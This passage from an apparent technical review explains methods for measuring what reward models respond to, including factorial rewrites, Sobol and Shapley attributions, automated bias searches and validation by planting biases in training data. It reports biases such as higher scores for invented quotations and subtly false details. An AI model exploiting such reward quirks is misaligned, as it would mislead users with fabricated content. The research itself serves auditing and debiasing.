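A factorial set of rewrites tests the explanation directly. From each answer, the rewriter produces all four combinations of correct or incorrect and brief or detailed. The interaction is the effect of detail in the correct versions minus its effect in the incorrect ones:

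[R(1,1) − R(1,0)] − [R(0,1) − R(0,0)] = 1 − (−1) = 2

where the first number in each bracket is C and the second is D. Without an interaction, the result would be 0.

The effect of correctness also depends on detail, since correcting a brief answer adds 2 points and correcting a detailed one adds 4. Such interactions matter when a method holds one attribute constant to isolate another, as *CoLD* (2025) does with length and correctness in models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. If the two interact, the estimated effect of correctness depends on the length at which researchers measure it.

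Changing one attribute at a time does not identify interactions, as *BiAxisBias* (2026) notes about its audit of social bias in language models. The main part of the audit changed one factor at a time across 18 conditions, so the researchers looked for interactions in separate results covering all 24 combinations of four factors.

Similar averages can also make two sets of preferences look more alike than they are. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) used language models in place of human participants in experiments where they chose between profiles with several attributes. The models reproduced people's average preferences for single attributes fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations that people chose.

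### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input, including through interactions. The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed the indices that most of this work uses. *Look at the Variance!* (2021), which applies them to the decisions of neural networks, defines two for each input. The first-order index measures the share of the variance that an input explains by itself, and the total index adds its share in every interaction:

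First-order index of attribute i = Var(E[R | Aᵢ]) / Var(R)

Total index of attribute i = E[Var(R | all attributes except Aᵢ)] / Var(R)

The four scores in the example are 0, −1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.5. Incorrect answers average −0.5 and correct ones average 2.5. The variance of these two averages is 2.25, so the first-order index of correctness is 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.9. Brief and detailed answers both average 1, so the first-order index of detail is 0.

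The total index of detail measures how much the score varies with detail when correctness is fixed. The scores are 0 and −1 for incorrect answers, and 2 and 3 for correct ones. Each pair has a variance of 0.25, and dividing this by the total variance of 2.5 gives an index of 0.1.

To compute the total index of correctness, we hold detail fixed and vary correctness. The scores are 0 and 2 for brief answers, with a variance of 1, and −1 and 3 for detailed ones, with a variance of 4. The average of these variances is 2.5. Dividing it by the total variance of the scores, which is also 2.5, gives a total index of 1.0.

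The two total indices add up to 1.1 because both include the interaction. Variance depends on squared differences, which makes small effects look even smaller, so an attribute that moves every score by a point can have a total index of only 0.1. The indices also have no sign, so researchers need the average effects to see whether an attribute raises or lowers scores.

The indices, like average effects, depend on the mix of responses. If 90 percent of the answers were correct, the total index of detail would rise from 0.10 to about 0.24 and its average effect from 0 to 0.8, even though the reward model stayed the same.

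The standard calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. In *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, one input had a first-order index of 0.69 but a total index of only 0.48, which should be impossible with independent inputs. That input had a correlation of just −0.30 with another input. A factorial set of rewrites makes the attributes independent by design, as long as the rewriter can produce every combination.

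No published study appears to have calculated Sobol indices for the attributes that affect the scores of a reward model or a language-model judge. *COCKATIEL* (2023) comes close, using total Sobol indices to rank the concepts that influence a text classifier. It varies those concepts inside the classifier rather than by rewriting the text.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide a total among the players who produced it together. Each player's share is the average amount they add across every order in which the players could join. The shares always add up to the total, as *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) explains. If the players are attributes, the total can be the difference in score between two responses.

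In the example, a correct, detailed answer scores 3 points more than an incorrect, brief one. Adding correctness first raises the score by 2 points, and adding detail then raises it by 1. Adding detail first lowers the score by 1 point, and adding correctness then raises it by 4. Averaging over the two orders gives correctness a Shapley value of 3 points and detail a value of 0, so the Shapley value hides the effect of detail just as the average effect does.

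Dividing the variance between the attributes, instead of a score difference, avoids this cancellation. Each attribute gets half of the interaction, which gives correctness a share of 0.95 and detail a share of 0.05. Unlike the total Sobol indices, these shares add up to 1.

Several studies have used Shapley values to explain preferences without rewriting responses. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rate step-by-step explanations on twelve attributes, then trained a separate model to predict which explanations people preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the most influential attributes. But the results depended partly on which model supplied the ratings. On one dataset, informativeness counted against an explanation when GPT-4o rated the attributes and in its favour when Gemini 2.5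 Flash did.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured 84 features of each response and trained a small neural network to predict from them how likely a reward model was to agree with the human preference. For pairs outside the reward model's training data, the network explained 52 percent of the variation on one dataset and 38 percent on another. The study's Shapley values describe this network, so they give little information about the variation it left unexplained. They also measure how features contribute to the reward model's predicted agreement with people, not to the scores it gives.

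### The cost of testing combinations

Testing every combination of k attributes takes 2ᵏ versions of each response. Two attributes need 4 versions, five need 32, and the fifteen on Jiang and colleagues' list need 32,768. Reber and colleagues paid about 0.12 cents per rewrite at 2024 prices, so producing all 32,768 versions of 500 film reviews would cost nearly $20,000.

Most of that money would go towards estimating interactions among many attributes at once. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018) gives formulas for counting the effects. Fifteen attributes have 15 separate effects, 105 interactions between two attributes and 455 among three. Researchers could estimate only the separate effects and two-attribute interactions by changing each attribute alone and each pair together. This takes 120 rewrites per response,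 or about $72 for the same 500 reviews, but it assumes that interactions among three or more attributes are small.

A factorial design also requires rewrites that change several attributes at once, and Chang and colleagues found large off-target changes when language models had to adjust three together. The version whose attributes stay the same should also pass through the rewriter. Researchers could first test attributes one at a time, then use a factorial design for the few whose effects vary most between responses.

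No published study appears to have used a full factorial set of rewrites to measure interactions in reward model scores, but *RM-Bench* (2024) already contains much of what a small factorial set would need. It has a better and a worse response to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every style of the better response with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that FsfairX scored the better response higher in 88 percent of comparisons when the better response had the more elaborate style, but in only 50 percent when the worse response did.

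These accuracies show that style matters, but they do not measure its interaction with quality. The reward model in the worked example would be 100 percent accurate in every comparison, because even a brief correct answer scores higher than any incorrect one. Researchers could calculate the interaction from the six scores for each prompt by comparing how much a more elaborate style adds to the better response with how much it adds to the worse one.

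The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues does not include an expanded version of the incorrect answer, one of the four combinations of correctness and length. It can therefore show that length changes which answer scores higher, but not whether length has the same effect on correct and incorrect answers.

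## Finding attributes that no list contains

Every method described so far starts from a list of attributes, so it can't detect a reward model's sensitivity to anything left off the list. Jiang and colleagues' fifteen attributes don't include the spacing between words, for example, yet extra spaces can raise a reward model's score. Researchers have looked for unlisted attributes in reward models' scores and internal workings, and in preference data.

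### Searching for biases automatically

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose attributes, test them and refine the most promising ones. They searched only for biases, which they define as attributes that the reward model favours but a trusted judge dislikes. For each attribute A, they calculate

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

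J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A

and count A as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. A tie counts as half a preference. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic that stood in for human raters.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. In a preliminary test, formatting an answer as a list changed the score by 0.02 points on average over a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

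For each topic, the search works as follows:

1. Six open language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model receives several answers to one prompt and looks for features that are more common in the low-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores beforehand, so these are really the answers that the reward model preferred. The reversal encourages the language model to look for faults. After merging similar suggestions, the researchers start with up to 64 candidates.
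3. GPT-5 mini adds each candidate attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model scores the versions with and without the attribute, and the judge compares them.
4. The search discards the weakest candidates on each measure. From the rest, it keeps about 16 that offer the best combinations of a high R(A) and a low J(A).
5. A language model writes four variations of each surviving candidate, and the search returns to step 3. After five rounds of testing, it keeps up to ten candidates.

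The researchers then tested the remaining attributes on new prompts with three rewriters, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They manually removed duplicates and kept only the attributes that people would find undesirable.

They applied the search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), one of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested. In March 2026 it ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidate attributes from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on prompts that the search had not used, 10 of them met the researchers' statistical standard for showing both that the reward model preferred the attribute and that the judge disliked it.

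### Extra spaces and invented details

The most surprising bias was a preference for three spaces between words instead of one. The search began with questions about politics. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the first candidate attribute was spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points. The search then tried repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91, before arriving at triple spaces. In the final test, triple spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 2 percent of pairs.

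The effect varies widely between topics:

| Topic | Average effect of triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Confirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The chatbot's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| Mathematics problems | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

Triple spaces raised the average score in 13 of the 20 topics, although two of these increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect across all 20 topics is only about 0.07 points. A global profile that weighted every topic equally would therefore have shown almost no sensitivity to spacing, even if someone had thought to include it.

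The search also found a preference for invented evidence. When users asked about plausible but fictitious events, adding a made-up quotation from a named official or organisation raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a more general bias, so they wrote a broader attribute themselves, the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16 percent of pairs.

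Some of the other biases may have a simpler explanation, which is that the reward model gives a bare refusal a higher score when almost any sentence is added to it. Many of the published examples start from a very short refusal. In one, a user asks for confirmation that aircraft contrails are a cover story for population control, and the answer is "I can't help with that." The rewriter adds a sentence recommending a mental health professional, which takes the answer from 5 words to 18. On this topic, adding such a recommendation raised the score by 2.5 to 3.2 points, one of the largest effects in the study. The rewriter had instructions to keep the length about the same, but that's hardly possible when the original has five words. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length would test this explanation.

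### Refining candidates or proposing them all at once

To test whether refinement helps, the researchers compared the five-round search with a three-round version and a single round. Each version tested 320 candidates per topic. The single round started with 64 candidates and added four variations of each without first checking which were promising.

They scored each version on the strength and variety of the biases it found. A bias counts for less if its description resembles that of a stronger one:

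total = Σ R(Aᵢ) × (1 − highest similarity to a stronger bias)

If a search finds biases of 2.0 and 1.5 points whose descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. Two unrelated biases of the same strengths would total 3.5. The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round version. But each version ran only once, and only six topics produced any biases that passed validation, so the evidence that refinement helps is weak.

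Another experiment gives a reason to expect refinement to help. The researchers changed a reward model's scores for answers that opened with a word such as "Certainly", contained headings or contained lists, and checked whether step 2 proposed the right feature. It often did, even when they added much larger random changes to the scores. Success depended on how many of the sampled answers had the feature, because the language model had little to compare if almost all or almost none of them did. None of the sampled answers about politics had triple spaces, so the search could reach that attribute only by varying an earlier candidate.

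### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* starts from individual comparisons instead of topics. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to propose behaviours that might explain why one response scores higher than another. It then checks each behaviour with the two tests described earlier, adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

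One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The proposed explanation is that the higher-scoring response answers the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and moving the direct answer to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. Both results support the explanation. However, the lower-scoring response had muddled the facts by mentioning cattle's "wings or the ability to fly", so the added sentence gave it a clear, correct answer as well as a direct opening. Moving the answer in the other response kept the facts and changed mainly their order, so its 1.3-point effect is probably closer to the value of a direct opening.

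The researchers trained the explainer in two stages. It first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 comparisons. It then generated several sets of explanations for 4,000 other comparisons, and the researchers ran both tests on them. They paired a group of explanations that passed both tests with an equal number that did not, and used direct preference optimisation to make the explainer more likely to produce the successful group. This method trains a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The trained explainer can describe a new comparison without any rewriting, but checking the description still requires the two tests.

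The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new comparisons per reward model, with three explanations for each. The explainer is Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from the fixed list | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Explainer after imitation | 32 | 27 | 38 |
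| Explainer after both stages | 48 | 41 | 43 |

The second stage improved the explainer on all three reward models. Training and this evaluation used different versions of GPT-5 to rewrite the responses, so the gain is less likely to come from learning patterns specific to one version.

The comparison with the fixed list is less informative. GPT-4o picked three of Jiang and colleagues' attributes for each pair, and the researchers tested those names as explanations but did not test flip rates. An attribute such as clarity can matter a lot across a dataset and still explain little about a particular pair.

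The low pass rates may also have another cause. On FsfairX, the fixed attributes passed the addition test only 27 percent of the time and the removal test 28 percent, whereas about half of the explanations would pass each test if rewriting moved scores up or down at random. An earlier step checks whether the behaviour is clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response, and a broad attribute such as clarity will often fail this check. If such cases counted as failures, the 21 percent partly measures how well the attributes distinguish the responses, as well as how the reward model reacts to them.

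Specific explanations can also reveal preferences that an attribute such as correctness would miss. One prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to a step-by-step solution ending in v = 24 and 2.4 points to the bare answer v = 4. Both answers are wrong, since v = −1. The explainer identified the step-by-step presentation as a reason for the preference. Removing it lowered the first score by 3.6 points, and adding it raised the second by 1.3.

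### From local explanations to global ones

To find general patterns, the researchers generated explanations for 100 comparisons scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They converted each explanation into a numerical encoding of its meaning and grouped the explanations with similar encodings. One language model summarised each group, and another merged the summaries and removed any that were too specific to a task. This left 15 global explanations, including preferences for visible structure, concrete examples, friendly language and explicit statements of confidence.

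These explanations have no effect sizes, so they don't amount to a sensitivity profile. Some also appear to conflict. According to one, the model favours direct answers without digressions, while according to another it favours answers that expand beyond the question. Both can be true on different prompts, but finding out when each applies would require adding and removing each behaviour across a stated set of prompts.

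The researchers also looked for potential biases in 50 comparisons. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where RM-Mistral-7B disagreed with the human label. This left six candidates, including padding, impressive-sounding language and precise but unnecessary uncertainty ranges. A disagreement with one human label doesn't prove that the candidate behaviour caused the error, since the response may have other faults.

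To reduce such biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add the features each reward model favored to responses that people had rejected, then trained the model to keep preferring the other response. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent for FsfairX, from 70.2 to 78.7 percent for RM-Mistral-7B and from 76.9 to 78.0 percent for the newer Skywork model. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced about 60 to 70 percent of these gains. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general benchmark, rose or fell by less than two points.

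### Scoring every single-token response

Another method, which requires neither proposals nor rewriting, uses a reward model to score every possible one-token response to a prompt, then ranks the tokens by score. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In 2025, researchers did this with ten open reward models and prompts about values. Models trained for similar purposes ranked the tokens very differently, and rephrasing the prompt could change the scores considerably. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens and showed some biases towards particular social groups.

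This search tests every token in the vocabulary, including those nobody would have thought to try, but it covers only one-token responses. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token responses, so testing every possible sentence is infeasible. The search therefore can't find a preference for triple spacing or invented quotations, and a token that scores well alone may have little effect in a full answer.

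### Features inside the reward model

Researchers can also look for unlisted attributes in the numbers that a reward model computes before it produces a score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those numbers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any text. If h is the reward model's final list of numbers, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

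where b is a constant, aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and dᵢ is its direction. The last layer of a typical reward model calculates the score as w · h plus a constant, so feature i adds about aᵢ × (w · dᵢ) points. A feature with a strength of 2 and a value of 0.3 for w · dᵢ would add 0.6 points.

This shows which internal features contribute to a score without any rewriting. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most, and the description may be wrong. A feature may also respond to several qualities. The calculation applies directly only to the last layer and leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues used this method to look for undesirable features that raised the reward, but had less success than with their search. They still consider the approach promising.

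### Searching preference data for shortcuts

A reward model may learn a superficial pattern because the pattern predicts the human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search datasets for such patterns. A language model reads samples without their labels and describes recurring surface features. It also writes a short program for each feature that returns true or false for any text, for example by counting list items. Researchers can then test the pattern on every example by running the program instead of asking a language model to judge.

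This search was applied to the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the safety part, the odds of a response being the preferred one were 161 times as high when it contained an apologetic refusal. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting were associated with the rejected responses. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

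Ravuru and Srivastava describe some of these patterns as known reward model biases, but they did not test a reward model on this data. Because RewardBench 2 is also a benchmark, a model could score well on it by using these patterns as shortcuts, though the patterns alone don't establish whether any model does.

Their experiments with text classifiers show that a model doesn't always rely on a pattern associated with a label. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they found ten such patterns, then edited each one out of the text to see whether the prediction changed. Of the two related language models they tested, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern affected neither model, although it was strongly associated with a label (odds ratio of 10). On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect.

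### What each approach can miss

| Approach | Where candidates come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic search | Sampled answers and variations on earlier candidates | Attributes unrelated to any early candidate, or that require large rewrites |
| Trained explainer | Differences between two responses | Qualities that both responses share |
| Single-token scoring | The model's whole vocabulary | Anything that takes more than one token |
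| Sparse autoencoder | The model's internal numbers | Features that are hard to interpret or that the autoencoder can't rebuild |
| Pattern search in data | Recurring surface features in a dataset | Qualities that simple code can't detect, such as sarcasm |

The approaches can also be combined. Researchers can treat a dataset pattern or an internal feature as a candidate attribute, add it to responses, and measure how the score changes. The trained explainer and the automatic search already include this step, but the explainer tests only one pair at a time. A finding from any of these sources should be tested over many prompts before it is included in a sensitivity profile.

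### False discoveries

Testing many candidates makes some of them look important by chance. With 320 candidates for each of 20 topics, the automatic search can test 6,400 attributes. If none of them affected the reward model, a 5 percent significance threshold would still produce about 320 apparent effects. Requiring the judge to dislike the attribute would remove only some of these.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues apply it only to the candidates that reach validation, not all 320. This is legitimate because validation uses new prompts, so lucky results from the search don't carry over.

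Ravuru and Srivastava use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × α / m

where α is the accepted share of false findings, then accepts the first k results. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, with the other six above 0.1. With α = 0.05, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the method accepts four results. Bonferroni's correction would accept only the first. Ravuru and Srivastava then repeat the test on data they had set aside and keep only the patterns that pass again.

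*RewardExplainer* has less protection against chance when it tests explanations for a single pair. Suppose the explainer proposes ten behaviours that have no effect, and rewriting moves each score up or down at random. Each behaviour then has a 25 percent chance of passing both tests, and the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Requiring a minimum change in score, or repeating the tests with several rewriters, would lower this risk.

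Testing on new prompts doesn't correct errors that come from the rewriter, because the same error appears in every sample. The automatic search used only GPT-5 mini until validation, so it could favour attributes that seemed important because of GPT-5 mini's off-target changes. In the final test, 12 of the 17 candidates had their largest effect with GPT-5 mini, when about 6 would be expected if the three rewriters were equivalent. For example, using long paragraphs instead of short bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the score by 6.4 points with GPT-5 mini but by only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two rewriters. These results are some evidence of that bias, but GPT-5 mini may also have made stronger changes.

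Wang and colleagues guard against this by requiring a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. But they apply the rule to the reward model and the judge separately, so the two rewriters that pass for one need not be the two that pass for the other. One confirmed bias was encouraging conspiracy theorists to document their observations. When Claude Haiku 4.5 added the encouragement, the score rose, but the judge slightly preferred the result. When Grok 4.1 Fast added it, the judge disliked the result, but the score didn't rise. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites both raised the score and were disliked by the judge, as the definition of a bias requires. Only one rewriter also met both conditions for another of the ten, describing common mistakes that expose unethical behaviour, if a rise of 0.1 points with a margin of error of 0.5 counts as no effect.

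## Checking whether a sensitivity profile is accurate

Researchers have no known correct answer to compare a sensitivity profile with, except in artificial tests such as those with planted typos and a sentiment classifier. The add-and-remove tests check only one explanation at a time. Agreement with human judges does not measure a profile's accuracy, since an accurate profile may show that a reward model rewards the wrong things.

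Repeating the measurement is the weakest check on a whole profile, because the measurement can be wrong in the same way every time. Stronger checks compare the profiles of reward models whose training differs in known ways, or plant a bias in a reward model and test whether it appears in the profile. The most demanding check uses the reward model to select responses or train a language model, then tests whether the results match the profile.

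### Sampling error

A flip rate p measured on n comparisons has an approximate 95 percent interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A flip rate of 30 percent on 150 comparisons has a margin of about 7 points either way. With 600 comparisons, the margin falls below 4 points. For an average treatment effect, the margin is 1.96 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the n individual score changes.

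Jiang and colleagues tested their probes on draws of 30 comparisons, and the results varied widely between draws. On *HelpSteer2*, the share of comparisons in which both responses had a flipping probe averaged 33 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

Two attributes can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap, because researchers test them on the same comparisons. Suppose the politeness probe flips 45 of 150 preferences and the clarity probe flips 54. Only comparisons where exactly one probe flips the preference help show which attribute matters more. If both probes flip the same 40 preferences, 5 flip only for politeness and 14 only for clarity. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. If both probes flip only 20 of the same preferences, the split is 25 to 34, which would happen by chance about 30 percent of the time.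 The flip rates are 30 and 36 percent in both cases, so a profile should also report how often both attributes' probes flip the same preference.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of a whole ranking by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from their comparisons, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking each time. Each draw should take a comparison together with all its probes, since they share one margin. If an attribute ranks third in the profile but anywhere from second to ninth in the new samples, its exact rank is unreliable.

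### Changing the rewriter, the wording and the dataset

Jiang and colleagues used only GPT-4o to write their probes, though they note that the quality of the probes can depend on the language model. They compared three wordings of the rewriting prompt but didn't report whether the attributes ranked in the same order under each. Their rankings may therefore partly reflect how GPT-4o writes or how the prompt was worded.

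In the automatic search for biases, the measured effect of one attribute ranged from 0.3 to 6.4 points depending on the rewriter. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* used two language models, gpt-oss and Gemma-4-31B-it, to rewrite claims in four ways, and measured how the rewrites changed a fact-checking model's confidence. One kind of rewrite changed confidence in true claims by nearly the same amount with both rewriters, 0.054 with gpt-oss and 0.056 with Gemma. Another changed confidence in false claims by −0.021 with gpt-oss but only −0.003 with Gemma. The fact-checking model came from a different family than either rewriter, in case it favoured text from its own family. The same precaution makes sense for reward models, which are usually adapted language models.

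Disagreement between two prompt wordings is harder to interpret, because the wordings may define the attribute differently and both results may be correct.

Reber and colleagues describe a check that requires only one rewriter. If rewriting changes only the attribute, then switching the attribute and switching it back should restore the original distribution of scores. When they did this for sentiment in HH-RLHF responses, ArmoRM's scores shifted, so the rewriter, GPT-4o, must have changed something else. The shift doesn't invalidate the double-rewrite estimate, which compares two rewritten texts. Matching distributions wouldn't prove that the rewrites changed only the attribute, because other changes could reverse along with it.

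Profiles can also differ between datasets without either being wrong. For rejected responses in the helpful data, pythia was slightly less sensitive than v1 and v2, but in *HelpSteer2* it was much more sensitive to every attribute. The *HelpSteer2* responses are far longer, at about 800 words compared with a few sentences in the helpful data. If each dataset is split in half and the two halves give similar profiles, a difference between the datasets probably isn't sampling error.

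Edits that shouldn't matter provide a baseline for all these comparisons. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether reward models keep their preferences after changes such as extra spaces around punctuation or a random Twitter username at the end of the user's instruction. If changing an attribute flips preferences no more often than adding the username does, there is little evidence that the reward model responds to the attribute itself.

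### Known differences in training

Two reward models with the same architecture but different training data should have profiles that reflect that difference. The table shows how closely the attribute rankings of Jiang and colleagues' three models agree, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Data | Responses | v1 and v2 | v1 and pythia | v2 and pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Chosen | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
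| | Rejected | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Helpful | Chosen | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| | Rejected | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Chosen | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| | Rejected | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Of the three models, only v2 was trained on the harmless data. On chosen responses from that data, its sensitivity ranking barely matched those of the other two. It reacted most to changes in harmlessness, whether the response avoided answering, how it handled private information, and neutrality. Jiang and colleagues regard this as an encouraging validation of their method. It is some evidence that the method works, because random errors would be unlikely to produce a pattern that fits v2's training data so well.

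But the result concerns one model, and the researchers did not publish a prediction beforehand. If they had named those four attributes in advance, a random ranking would have had a 1 in 1,365 chance of putting them in the top four. Other attributes, such as appropriateness, might have seemed just as fitting afterwards. If any four of six attributes would have counted as a success, the chance rises to about 1 in 91.

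The pattern also disappears on rejected responses from the same data, where v2 and pythia agree more closely than any other pair. On *HelpSteer2*, pythia is the outlier, possibly because its architecture is different. But v1 and v2 share an architecture, so their difference on the harmless data must have another cause.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made a comparison that allows more predictions for one model, FsfairX. They counted how often six features appeared in the preferred and rejected responses in its 700,000 training pairs. They then removed each feature from responses that had it and measured how often FsfairX preferred the original, using 200 pairs per feature.

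| Feature | In preferred responses | In other responses | FsfairX prefers the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |

FsfairX favoured the four features that were more common in preferred responses and disfavoured the two that were less common. If each direction were a coin toss, all six would match 1 time in 64. The training data predicted the direction of each preference but not its strength. For example, lists had the largest gap in frequency, but FsfairX preferred bold text much more strongly.

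Zhang and colleagues report that the chatbot Zephyr's preferences also match its training data, but their figures contradict this. Exclamation marks were less common in the preferred responses of its training data (22.5 percent, compared with 24.0 percent), yet Zephyr favoured them 72 percent of the time. Bold text and emojis were more common in the preferred responses, but Zephyr disfavoured both. Zephyr isn't an ordinary reward model, since its score for a response depends on how much preference training raised the response's probability. Still, the case shows that training data is an imperfect guide, because when a measured preference doesn't match the data, the measurement may be wrong or the model may have learned something other than the pattern in the data.

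### Planting a known bias

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by putting a bias into a reward model themselves. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of *UltraFeedback* pairs. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses were identical except that one used bold text or a list, and labelled that response as preferred. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on the different mixtures and tested each model on 200 pairs per format.

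| Added training data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% biased towards the tested format | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% biased towards the tested format | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% biased towards the tested format | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% biased towards lists | not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 83.0% | 80.0% |

A few hundred biased pairs were therefore enough to create a strong preference. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points near 57.5 percent, so chance could explain the increase to 61.0 percent but not the increase to 88.0 percent.

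These models offer a way to test a sensitivity profile. One team would train several reward models with different amounts of biased data, and another would measure their profiles without knowing which was which. An accurate method should find little preference for lists in the unbiased model and a stronger preference in models trained on more biased data. Measured sensitivity to unrelated attributes, such as correctness, should change little. If sensitivity to every attribute appeared to change, the rewriter might be adding lists to all its probes.

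Zhang and colleagues created their test pairs in the same way as the biased training pairs, so their measurements show that the bias is present but don't show whether a flip rate or a RATE estimate based on a language model's rewrites would find it.

Planting a bias also doesn't determine how many points it should add to a score. When Zhang and colleagues added equal amounts of data for bold text and lists, the preference for bold text tended to dominate, so they had to use more data for lists. The test is therefore best for checking the direction and order of effects. A bias towards bold text is also easy to define and remove, so measuring it correctly wouldn't show that the same method can measure helpfulness, which overlaps with many other attributes.

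### Comparing the profile with what optimisation produces

If a reward model favours lists, a language model trained to score highly on it should use more of them. The quickest way to test this is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Zhang and colleagues did this with the reward model they had biased towards bold text and lists. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

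They also used this reward model to train a language model that rarely used bold text. The table shows what share of its responses contained each format.

| Training | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Preference training on one batch of its own responses | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Preference training in three rounds, with new responses each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

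Bold text and lists both became more common in every case, as a profile would predict, but the size of the increase depended on the training method and on what the language model already wrote. The reward model had similar preferences for the two formats, at 83 percent for bold text and 80 percent for lists, but the first batch contained hardly any bold text to reinforce.

This kind of test needs a comparison with a reward model that has no planted bias. In the best-of-n experiment, both formats also became more common with such a model. Without that comparison, a researcher could attribute the whole increase to the planted bias.

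Before optimising, researchers should write down which direction they expect each attribute to move. They also need to measure the attributes without using the reward model's scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing at least two base models from different families, because the same reward model can have different effects on each.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

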